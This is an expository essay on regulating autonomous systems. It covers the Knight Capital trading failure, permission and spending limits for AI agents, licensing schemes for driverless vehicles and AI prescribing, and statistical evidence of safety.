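Financial regulators limit software by amount instead of place. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a market access rule for brokers whose systems send orders directly to exchanges. A broker's controls must block any order that would take a customer or the broker over a pre-set credit or capital threshold. They must also block duplicate orders and orders with an erroneous price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period. The broker sets these limits, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

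On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost Knight Capital more than $460 million. The broker accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight installed new software on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. The new software reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, so the flag switched Power Peg on again on the missed server.

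When the market opened, the eighth server began to fill 212 customer orders and did not stop. In about 45 minutes it sent millions of orders, which produced 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of others it did not own.

Staff had several chances to intervene. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but it did not display the limits or block orders. Engineers then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

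A cap on the size of each order would probably not have helped, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. Knight had a cap on prices, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. A cap on Knight's total position would have stopped the losses early. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had never connected that limit to the software that sent orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit could have halted the router almost at once. The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and for having no procedure to halt the router when it behaved abnormally.

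A stop function for a trading system has to act early because a broker that stops trading still owns whatever it has bought. A car, by contrast, is usually safer parked at the roadside than moving.

The market access rule had applied in full since 30 November 2011, eight months before the failure. Knight's internal review had concluded that the firm complied, and its chief executive had signed a certificate that mentioned only "processes" for complying. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. A regulator that requires a limit therefore needs to check that the software enforces it, for example by having the firm submit a test order that its system should reject.

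### Limits for agents that have no roads

A general-purpose agent works through email, databases and payment systems, so whoever deploys it has to use permissions to limit what it can do. Arora and colleagues call this limit the "delegated-autonomy boundary". It covers what people may delegate to the agent, with how much authority and oversight, and how control returns to them. Developers often bury these decisions in prompts and software settings. Arora and colleagues would put them in a written policy that sorts actions into those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose and those it may never take. They sort the actions of their hospital discharge agent this way.

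Several kinds of limit can take the place of a map:

- **Permitted tools and data.** An agent with no connection to a bank account cannot empty it, however badly it misunderstands its task.
- **Spending caps.** These work like a broker's capital threshold.
- **Reversible actions only.** The agent may write drafts or place orders that the company can cancel, but may not make final payments.
- **Approval for listed acts.** The agent prepares a contract, for instance, and a person signs it.
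- **Expiry.** The agent's authority ends on a set date, when the task is finished or when the software changes. Arora and colleagues would have the deployer retest the limits as well as the agent's accuracy whenever the underlying model changes.

The policy should also define when the agent should stop trying. Arora and colleagues point out that whether an agent keeps trying is a design decision, and that agents often run out of control because nobody made that decision. Their discharge agent stops if information is still missing from a patient's chart after two hours.

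How tight the limits need to be depends on how independently the agent works. Safin and Balta rank an agent's power to act on five levels. At the lowest, it can only reason about text it is given. At the next three, it can use safe local tools, then read outside sources, then make changes that are easy to undo. At the highest, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. They argue that a highly autonomous agent should have only as much power as it can use reliably without help, because people catch fewer of its errors, while an agent under close supervision can safely have more.

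Safin and Balta support this with reasoning and a sketched graph, not measurements. Their argument also implies that the limits should loosen as models become more reliable, though a rare error can still do serious damage if nobody can reverse it.

Checkpoints and escalation are two ways to bring a person back into an agent's work. A checkpoint pauses the work at a fixed step, whatever the agent has produced. With escalation, the agent decides when it needs help. Escalation interrupts people less often, but it relies on the agent to recognise that it has reached its limit, which is the same weakness Waymo's cars have at roadworks.

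Sometimes the best limit is not to use an agent at all. Arora and colleagues propose that developers justify using an agent instead of simpler software and set a target in advance, such as cutting discharge delays by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. A proposed code-review agent fails their criteria because its steps are predictable enough for a simpler tool.

### A policy for a purchasing agent

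Buying is a demanding test of such limits. Safin and Balta's example of the configuration that is hardest to deploy is an agent that carries out a whole procurement and writes to official records at every step. Suppose instead that a chain of twelve cafés wants an agent to order its supplies. A fixed reordering rule could handle most paper cups, but the chain wants software that can compare quotes and find substitutes during shortages. Its written policy might look like this, with invented amounts:

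| Part of the policy | Terms |
|---|---|
| Task | Keep the cafés stocked with 300 listed items |
| Tools and data | Stock counts, suppliers' quotes and the purchasing system, including its messages to suppliers; no access to bank accounts |
| Allowed alone | Orders from 25 approved suppliers that allow free cancellation for 24 hours, up to £500 an order, £2,000 a day and £20,000 a month |
| Needs the manager's approval | Orders above £500 and up to £5,000; orders without free cancellation; prices more than 15% above the last one paid; substitutes for listed items. Requests lapse after four hours without a reply |
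| Never allowed | Orders above £5,000; new suppliers; changes to payment details; splitting a purchase to stay under a cap |
| Triggers for stopping | A second order for the same item and café within 24 hours; three failed attempts at one order; any order that would exceed a daily or monthly cap |
| Fallback | Place no more orders, leave existing ones in place, and send the manager a list of open orders and low stocks. Restart only after the manager has recorded the cause |
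| Expiry | After 90 days, or immediately if the developer changes the model, until the chain has repeated its tests |

The agent can place a £420 order for coffee beans without asking anyone. A £1,900 order for cups printed with the chain's logo needs the manager's approval, because it exceeds £500 and the supplier will not take the cups back. Requiring approval protects the chain only if the manager reads the requests, which becomes less likely as the number of requests grows.

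Suppose a faulty scanner keeps reporting that one café has no cups. The agent orders £180 worth, sees that the count is still zero and tries to order again. The rule against repeat orders blocks the second order. If the agent picked a different listed cup each time, that rule would not apply, but the daily cap would stop the agent after eleven orders, at £1,980. The manager could then cancel all eleven within 24 hours.

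These limits belong in the purchasing system, which should refuse any order over the cap. If they appear only in the agent's instructions, no software enforces them, as was the case with Knight's $2 million limit. Even if the cap is well built, an order may get past it, and agency law then determines whether the chain must pay.

A legislator could require companies to write such a policy, enforce its caps outside the agent and keep records, but let them set the amounts. The market access rule takes this approach with brokers. Outsiders currently have little information about how safe deployed agents are. Arora and colleagues cite a 2025 index of 30 deployed agents, in which 25 had no disclosed internal safety evaluations and 23 had no third-party testing.

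### Vague words and permitted steps

Critics can object that many important limits are worded in ways that engineers cannot program directly and two inspectors may interpret differently. Examples are the EU's "safest possible place" and Arora and colleagues' own ban on actions "outside the delegated domain". Arora and colleagues accept part of this objection. Developers can already code lists of permitted tools, approval triggers and time limits on stored data, but limits on an agent's purpose need a more precise notation that nobody has yet developed.

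Pairing the vague term with a measurable trigger partly solves this problem. The cafés' policy doesn't define a fair price, but it refers any increase above 15% to a person. This trigger will sometimes delay a sensible order, and it will miss a supplier who raises prices by 14% every month. Vague wording is still useful after harm has occurred, when a court can decide whether an action fell within it, as courts already do with "reasonable care".

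A harder objection is that many permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. Knight's orders were mostly small and unremarkable, but together they nearly ruined the firm. Caps on totals work where the harm adds up in a single unit, such as pounds or shares. They do not help where the result differs in kind from the steps. For example, the cafés' agent is allowed to read confidential quotes and to message suppliers. If it shows one supplier's quote to a rival to get a lower price, it stays under every cap but may put the chain in breach of a confidentiality agreement.

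Arora and colleagues propose restricting combinations of tools and requiring a person or fixed software to check each change before the agent makes it. But an agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible sets of three, too many for most companies to review one by one. It is more practical to restrict a whole class of actions, for example by requiring approval for any message the agent sends after reading confidential data. That rule would catch the leaked quote even if nobody had foreseen it. It would not stop an agent from cancelling a hospital appointment to avoid an overdraft, unless someone had thought to add medical appointments to the approval list.

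Limits on individual companies also do little about errors that several companies make at once. Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in each of 37 stocks during those 45 minutes, and their prices moved by more than 10%. If ten brokers made a similar mistake on the same morning, they could together move prices just as far while each stayed within its own capital threshold. Only an exchange or a regulator that can see all the orders could set a limit on the total.

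## Can an autonomous system be licensed?

Operational limits protect the public only if somebody competent has judged them adequate. A licence, or authorisation, makes that judgement a condition of use, because nobody may use the system until a public body gives permission. Taxi drivers, medicines and aircraft all need a licence of this kind. It is less obvious who or what should hold the licence for an autonomous system, because several companies may share the work that a taxi driver used to do. One may write the driving software, another may build it into a car, and a third may run the fleet.

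### Four things a regulator can license

A licence can attach to the developer, to the AI model, to a product in a stated use, or to the operator.

A developer would earn a licence by showing competence, sound finances and good procedures for finding hazards. Licensing the developer lets the regulator step in before any product exists, and stop everything the firm sells by withdrawing one licence. But even a well-run firm can release a bad product, and a firm's documents may not reveal that it is badly run. Knight Capital, for example, had found its own controls compliant before its failure in 2012.

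When thousands of products run on the same model, licensing the model is attractive because a regulator can test it once. Such tests can measure, for instance, how readily the model helps somebody write malicious software. Testing the model alone cannot establish whether it is safe to let it order medicines, because that depends on the tools the deployer connects to it, the patients, and the staff who check the orders.

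Licensing a product for a stated use fits the danger most closely. With the eye-screening software IDx-DR, for example, the FDA could test exactly the task it was approving. But every new use needs a new assessment, and users may depart from the approved use, as American doctors lawfully do when they prescribe a drug for a condition that the FDA never assessed. This is easier to prevent with software, because a developer can, for example, program a car not to leave its approved area.

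An operator's licence covers the daily running of a system, such as cleaning the sensors, watching for trouble and sending help to a stranded car. An operator that leases its robotaxis can keep them off a flooded road, but it cannot repair software that misreads traffic cones.

### Staged approval

London and Danks argue that no single test can cover an autonomous car's unpredictable surroundings. They would license the product for its stated use, and they define the product as an "ensemble" of the hardware, the software and the developer's assumptions about where the vehicle will work, how much those places vary and how the vehicle should behave in each.

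The delivery truck, once approved to run from an airport to a few depots, would therefore become a new ensemble if its owner wanted it to deliver anywhere in the city. It would need new approval even if its hardware and software had not changed. Drug regulators reason similarly when a company wants to sell an approved pill for a different disease.

The regulator would approve a self-driving truck in stages, modelled on drug trials. In early-phase testing, the developer would use simulations and closed tracks to find out where the truck fails. It might cope with rain but lose the lane in low sun. The developer would also have to decide how to handle road closures, either by making the truck able to use any detour or by forbidding it to set out when its route is blocked. Before the truck goes onto real roads, the developer would give the regulator details of the hardware and software and the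 conditions in which it expects them to work.

Transitional testing happens on real roads under careful monitoring. It begins in ideal conditions, perhaps on dry Sunday mornings, and adds traffic, darkness and bad weather step by step. The developer designs each run to test a particular condition, for example by sending the truck to roadworks instead of waiting for it to come across them. This stage ends when the developer believes, and the regulator agrees, that the truck can work independently in its intended area.

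In confirmatory testing the truck does its normal job, at first with trained engineers supervising and logging every intervention. The developer checks that the truck recognises the situations it will meet on its routes and measures how reliably it handles them over an adequate period. The truck may need more testing after a fix. It then moves to monitored use, during which the regulator keeps receiving performance data and can order changes.

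London and Danks would let the regulator compel disclosure of data from every stage, with protection for trade secrets. A traditional vehicle regulator needs to know only that a car passed its test, but this regulator would also need to know how it passed, because it has to predict what the car will do in situations that nobody tested.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect. A drug trial can randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo, but an autonomous truck on one route has no control group. The crash record of human drivers on the same route is a rough substitute. Driving software also changes after approval, unlike a drug's molecule.

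Another difference is that patients in a clinical trial have consented to it, while pedestrians near a test truck have not. London and Danks accept this as a legitimate ethical concern, but reply that some learning on real roads is unavoidable and that a regulator with the power to halt the experiment is better than none. Learner drivers already practise among people who never agreed to it. But a learner makes mistakes in one car, while a software fault can affect a whole fleet at once, which is a good reason to cap the number of vehicles in the early stages.

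### Authorisation in Great Britain

Great Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* licenses the product in a stated use and provides for the licensing of operators. It also sets conditions for the company behind the product. In 2024 the government began a programme to implement the Act fully by 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the Future of Automated Vehicles*. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) sets out how the parts fit together. A company that wants to run driverless taxis would go through five steps:

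1. **Type approval.** The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) checks the vehicle against technical standards for safety and environmental performance, which for automated vehicles will closely follow the UN's.
2. **The self-driving test.** The company must have designed the vehicle so that some feature lets it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be capable of doing so safely and legally.
3. **The authorised self-driving entity.** A named company takes general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. It must be of good repute and good financial standing, and competent to meet its obligations.
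4. **Authorisation.** The permission covers a single vehicle or a whole type. It lists each self-driving feature, how to switch it on and off, and the locations and circumstances in which it passes the test. It takes effect when the government enters it in a public register.
5. **The operator's licence.** If a feature needs nobody in the vehicle who can take control, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The operator detects problems and responds to them. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives roadworthiness and breakdowns as examples of its duties.

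Under the self-driving test, a vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A level 2 car fails, however well it steers, because its driver has to watch the road. To travel legally, a vehicle needs "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", so the Act does not demand perfection before authorisation. The test also depends on location and circumstances, so the same car can pass on a motorway and fail in a town centre, which is how London and Danks wanted approval to work.

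A motorway feature would normally have a "user-in-charge", a person in the car who may have to take over. The car must give that person enough time to take over and must cope safely if nobody responds. The company would not need an operator's licence for this kind of feature. One firm may be both self-driving entity and operator, as many robotaxi companies would be, and the government has promised an integrated scheme for such firms.

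Ministers can suspend an authorisation while they investigate a suspicion. The law also lets them withdraw it once they are satisfied that the vehicle has broken a requirement, no longer passes the test everywhere it is authorised to drive, or has committed even one traffic infraction. The power to act on suspicion matters because a fault like Waymo's at roadworks may take months to diagnose, and the cars would otherwise keep driving in the meantime.

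Nobody yet knows how strictly officials will apply any of this. They cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and the government published a draft for consultation only in June 2026. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation document, leaves the details of the authorisation process to a later consultation. Dividing responsibility between the two companies could also be difficult. If mud on a camera makes a car misread a sign, the fault may lie with the operator who didn't clean it or with the self-driving entity whose software kept driving, and the regulator will have to decide whose permission to suspend.

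### The UN driving regulation

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving. They share a technical foundation but differ in legal force, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, including Japan, South Korea and the EU's members. Countries that apply it are bound by it and recognise one another's approvals. The other text, a global technical regulation, is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each of these countries should then begin adopting all or part of it, or give written notice of why it cannot.

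Under both texts, a manufacturer first needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards during development, production, deployment and use, which auditors examine. The manufacturer then tests the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must also show that its test methods, including the simulation software, are credible, according to a summary of the January draft in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). For example, a simulator that shows every pedestrian in perfect light would provide little evidence of how the system performs at dusk. Regulators audit the choice of test scenarios to see whether they cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

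The manufacturer brings this evidence together in a safety case. Under the UN Regulation, a national approval authority reviews the case and decides whether to approve the vehicle type. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles in use and report significant safety events.

This regime depends heavily on trust in the developer's procedures. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said in March 2026 that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). That approach suits a product that will face situations nobody can list in advance. But it requires officials who can tell whether a developer's argument is sound or merely well presented. Mutual recognition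 makes a weak review more serious, because it can put cars on the roads of all the other participating countries.

In November 2026, a UN working party submitted guidance meant to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules consistently, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs also records a British paper from September, which found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific provision for assessing them. The guidance has to deal with such gaps, because two authorities could check the same requirement quite differently, or one might not check it at all.

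The binding regulation is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would take effect in roughly a month. But under the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July, the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as a beginning, not "the definitive validation of this technology".

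Under Regulation No. 185, authorities approve a whole vehicle with regard to its driving system. British officials have since explored approving the driving system separately, as authorities already do with lights and tyres. A supplier could then sell one approved system to several carmakers without a full assessment each time. The officials' October paper, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, also lists three difficulties: the requirements are hard to split, suppliers may withhold information from carmakers, and legal responsibility is unclear. Only a few measurable properties of a tyre matter to the car, but driving software has to account for how quickly the particular car stops and what its sensors can detect, so the officials propose to keep validating the software in actual vehicles.

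### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is trying staged approval for prescribing, a task normally reserved for licensed professionals. The state had already let one company's AI system renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. On 5 October 2026, it began a pilot in which a Nolla Health system issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported that month. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

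Supervision loosens as the number of patients grows. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The biggest change comes at the 101st patient, because from then on a physician can no longer stop a wrong prescription before it reaches the patient.

Numbers this small can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the system made a dangerous choice for one patient in 20, the first 100 patients would almost certainly include a case. If it did so for one in 1,000, there would be about a 60% chance that the first 500 included none. That may be acceptable for creams and gels, since most mistakes would cause irritation or do nothing, but the same thresholds would be far too low for a blood thinner.

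The mix of patients matters as much as the count, for the same reason London and Danks distrust raw mileage. If hardly any of the 500 were pregnant, the pilot would provide little evidence about whether the system avoids treatments that are unsafe in pregnancy. A regulator could require a minimum number of patients from each group before loosening supervision for that group. It should also be able to keep a system at its current stage if the results are poor, whatever the count.

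### Certificates and licences for general-purpose AI

General-purpose agents have no stated use, unlike driverless taxis and acne software, so proposals to license these agents tend to base the license on something else.

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates". An outside body would certify the highest level on their five-level scale at which an agent may operate, given its model, its tools and its environment. To obtain a certificate, the developer would submit a structured argument that the agent stays within that level. A bank could then refuse to deal with uncertified agents, or require a person's signature for agents above a certain level.

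An agent's level of autonomy is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. Suppose the café chain's purchasing agent has a certificate for level 4, at which the user approves consequential steps. If the chain then gives the agent access to the company bank account, it may stay at level 4 while the possible loss grows from a few thousand pounds to everything in the account. A useful certificate would also have to list the permitted tools and tasks, which would make it close to a licence for a product in a stated use.

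Licensing is also difficult because a user can change an agent in minutes by rewriting its instructions or connecting a new tool, and no certifying body could reassess every variation. The body could instead concentrate on agents that perform acts the law already restricts, such as supplying medicines or moving other people's money. The pharmacy or bank dealing with the agent could check its certificate, much as a pharmacist checks that a prescriber is registered.

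Other proposals would license frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested this to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Licensees would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents.

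Licensing developers can address dangers that do not depend on a system's stated use. A regulator could require a developer to protect its model against theft, for example, or to test whether the model helps people attack computer networks. A developer's licence could also cover systems that the company uses internally and never sells. But it would not determine whether a hospital may let an agent sign discharge orders, so it can supplement the licensing of particular uses but not replace it.

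Legislators would also have to define who needs the licence. They could set a threshold for the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to measure, but developers keep learning to achieve the same results with less, so a fixed threshold would gradually miss models it was meant to cover. Capability tests track the danger better, but they can't determine who needs a licence to build a model, because the model has to be built before anyone can test it. And if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run a copy, even after the company's licence is revoked.

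### Cost, competition and capture

Licensing delays useful products as well as dangerous ones. London and Danks accept that their scheme would probably slow some development, but reply that societies accept the same trade-off with medicines. Buyers can respond to an unreliable phone by choosing another brand, whereas a failed car may kill somebody who never bought it. The reply is strongest where errors are severe and hard to reverse. It gives little support to licensing an agent that drafts emails, and delay also causes harm if the new system would have been safer than the people it replaces.

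Fixed costs also favour large companies. A hypothetical £10 million approval cost would add £500 to each car in a fleet of 20,000 and £50,000 to each in a fleet of 200. Altman's proposal met suspicion partly because OpenAI could afford a licence that a new rival might not be able to. London and Danks answer that licensing also protects careful firms from cheap competitors whose crashes would make the public distrust every autonomous car. That is true, but it doesn't help a careful newcomer with little money.

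Smaller first steps would help more. The Department for Transport explains that Britain already has separate approval processes for vehicles made in small numbers, with limits of 250 or 500 depending on the category. A regulator could similarly let a new company start with a few vehicles on one route and ask for evidence in proportion to that scale. Staged approval suits this well, provided the first stage is cheap.

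London and Danks also worry about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. They note that a few developers would bear the costs of their scheme while the benefits would be spread thinly over the public, so the developers have more reason to lobby. The risk is greater because most people who understand driving software work for the companies that sell it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one of the two secretaries of the UN workshop on applying Regulation No. 185 comes from OICA, the international association of carmakers. The officials depend on the industry for help in interpreting the rules that govern it, though this does not show capture.

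London and Danks hope that a regulator with access to every company's data would in time build expertise and design its own tests. Separating approval from investigation is a more immediate safeguard. In Britain the VCA will approve and authorise vehicles, but independent inspectors will investigate incidents to find their causes rather than assign blame. The inspectors could find that the VCA approved a car it should have refused.

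Tests also become outdated as developers learn what examiners look for, roads change, and the software in use soon differs from the version that passed. Some newer systems pose a further problem because they use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from perception to decision. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's delegation has pointed out that outsiders can see little of how such a model decides, and that investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure.

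London and Danks would reassess the ensemble after any change, which becomes very expensive if changes come every week. The Netherlands has suggested to the UN's vehicle experts that authorities instead check how a company manages its AI, from training data to monitoring, without re-approving each update to the model. Such a check stays valid longer than a test score, but it lets the company judge every new version itself. A regulator could combine the two approaches by letting an audited developer make routine updates and requiring a new approval whenever the vehicle gets a new task or area. London and Danks's truck could then receive a minor software fix without a new approval but would need one before leaving the depot route.

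## How safe is safe enough, and what evidence shows it?

Before licensing a system, a regulator has to decide how safe the system must be and what would count as proof. Driverless cars are the best-documented case, because governments have measured the risks of human driving for decades.

### Three standards for driverless cars

The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, which advise on law reform, reported on automated vehicles in January 2022. According to *Automated vehicles*, the British government's June 2026 consultation, they considered three standards:

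1. as safe as someone who drives competently and carefully;
2. as safe as someone who is never to blame for an accident;
3. safer overall than the average driver.

The third is the least demanding, because the average includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while looking at a phone. Suppose that drivers in one city cause 100 injury crashes per 100 million miles, and that these impaired or distracted drivers account for 10 million of the miles and 40 of the crashes. The other drivers cause 60 crashes in 90 million miles, or about 67 per 100 million. Driverless cars that cause 80 per 100 million miles are then safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a careful one.

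The second standard is the strictest. A car could still be in a crash, for example if somebody ran into it at a red light, but it could never be at fault. Applying this standard also requires someone to decide who was to blame for each collision.

Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions wanted driverless cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. The Law Commissions therefore recommended that the law require ministers to choose and publish a standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 narrowed that choice by requiring ministers to frame their statement of safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and so that British roads become safer than they would otherwise have been.

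### Why the draft chose "careful and competent"

The Act allows a standard equal to or higher than that of careful and competent drivers, and the June 2026 draft proposes the equal one. Lawyers already know the phrase, which is an advantage. It is the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely, according to *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, the government's page on its research with members of the public. Participants moderately supported the standard, and accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than average driving.

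The government's other main reason is that the new UN driving regulation also takes a competent and careful driver as its minimum. A higher British standard would place extra requirements on developers, which the government expects would delay the cars and any reduction in deaths they bring. It also says that nobody has defined a higher standard.

That last reason is weak, because nobody has clearly defined the chosen standard either. Ministers had asked for evidence on the standard in 2025 and received 80 responses, mostly from organisations such as road safety groups, insurers and vehicle developers. According to the government's summary, also called *Automated vehicles*, a few respondents pointed out that even the case law on careless driving contains no absolute standard.

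Some respondents thought "careful and competent" was too low a standard for self-driving cars. They said it was not a high standard even for people, and adopting it suggested the government accepted the current number of deaths and serious injuries. They argued that a machine that never gets distracted should do better. Several compared the cars with railways and aviation, where the public expects much more of the system than it does of a motorist. A survey by DG Cities gives their case some support, as it found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support for the cars.

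Others warned against a higher safety standard. They expected longer checks, higher costs and fewer new companies, and some doubted that anyone could measure compliance. One feared that very cautious cars would provoke people into driving more aggressively around them.

Supporters of a higher safety standard for driverless cars and supporters of a lower one can both argue that their standard would save lives. Suppose driverless cars could take over driving that now causes 150 deaths a year. Cars 20% safer than the drivers they replace would prevent 30 of those deaths, and cars 80% safer would prevent 120. If a higher standard delays the cars by a year but makes them 80% safer instead of 20%, 30 more people die during the delay. The safer cars then prevent 90 more deaths a year, which makes up for the delay within four months. But if developers would have reached 80% just as soon under the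 lower standard, the delay saves nobody. The dispute therefore depends on whether a stricter rule makes cars improve faster, and neither side offered much evidence on that.

The statement of safety principles is still a draft. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that the government would submit the statement for approval in 2027. Among early reactions, ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) calls the draft a "strong and sensible foundation". *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports the Institute of the Motor Industry's objection that the draft sets no competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. This could matter a good deal,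 because a car whose camera is two degrees out after a repair no longer matches the one the regulator assessed.

### Behaviour instead of a number

The draft turns the standard into ten principles. Most describe good driving: obey traffic law and the Highway Code, keep control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and weather, behave predictably, and take care around vulnerable people and emergency services. A car should also stay within its design limits. The sixth principle is that driverless cars should improve safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group. Without this principle, a fleet could injure more cyclists and still improve average safety by cutting deaths among car passengers.

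Under the tenth principle, any comparison with human drivers should use comparable places and sober, attentive, law-abiding drivers who are representative of those in Britain. A company therefore couldn't rely on showing that its vehicles drive more safely than the average driver in Phoenix.

Examiners can observe how a car drives before it goes into service. The agencies responsible for British driving tests and vehicle approval have adapted the driving examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter benchmark, which defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

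One respondent and one workshop participant suggested a numerical standard instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government rejects this for several reasons. British trials are too small to produce enough data, and crash rates vary between types of road. Some police forces have had problems recording collisions, which makes local comparisons unreliable. Crash figures also arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a car.

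These are good reasons for not relying on a number at first, but the link between behaviour and crashes is still an assumption. The government "considers" that cars which behave like careful drivers will make the roads safer. But a car can drive without error on every test route and still have a rare fault, as Waymo's cars did at roadworks, so the regulator will eventually have to count crashes.

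### What a clean record proves

Suppose the café chain tests its purchasing agent on 300 orders and finds no mistakes. The agent's true error rate may still be well above zero. An agent that gets 1% of orders wrong would pass this test about one time in 20, because its chance of getting all 300 orders right is 0.99^300, or about 0.05.

The same reasoning works for any number of trials. Let p be the chance of failure in a single trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

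(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/300, or 1%. An agent with a higher error rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the chain had reason to believe before the test.

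If the record for the first 500 patients in Utah's acne pilot showed no dangerous choices, the upper bound on the rate of such choices would be 0.6%, or about one patient in 167.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. This is the distance n at which 3/n equals 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover it.

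A single death during testing raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, even if the cars are very safe. In a country with half the American death rate, the distance doubles. This much driving would show only that the cars are no worse than the average driver, the lowest of the Law Commissions' three standards. Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing a 20% improvement in the death rate would take billions of miles.

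Measuring the rate of less severe events takes far less driving because they are more common. At the rate the RAND study used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, just under 4 million injury-free miles would be enough. Near misses and traffic offences are more frequent still, and many respondents to the British government wanted companies to report them. But a regulator can't simply infer the rate of deaths from the rate of minor incidents, because software that is very good at avoiding low-speed collisions could still fail to recognise a lorry lying across a motorway.

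### Miles in the wrong places

The formula assumes that the miles driven are representative of the miles to come. This is London and Danks's objection to the boast of two million accident-free miles. By the rule above, two million accident-free miles give an upper bound of one accident per 667,000 miles. If only 1% of that distance ran through roadworks, the bound for roadworks is based on only 20,000 miles, so it is one accident per 6,700 miles. If the car never drove through roadworks, its record puts no bound on that risk.

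London and Danks grant that high mileage has some value, since the car probably encountered several kinds of situation. Under their scheme, developers would also record how often the car meets something that the developers' model of its environment did not predict. If a car meets something unexpected every hour on a supposedly familiar route, the developer does not understand the route well enough, even if the car has not crashed.

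Changes to the car cause a similar problem. Strictly speaking, a new version of the driving software has driven zero miles. In practice, nobody would discard 50 million miles of evidence over a change to the timing of the indicators, but somebody has to explain why those miles are still evidence about the new version.

### Waymo's safety record

The British consultation cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. They also had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for the overall driving population.

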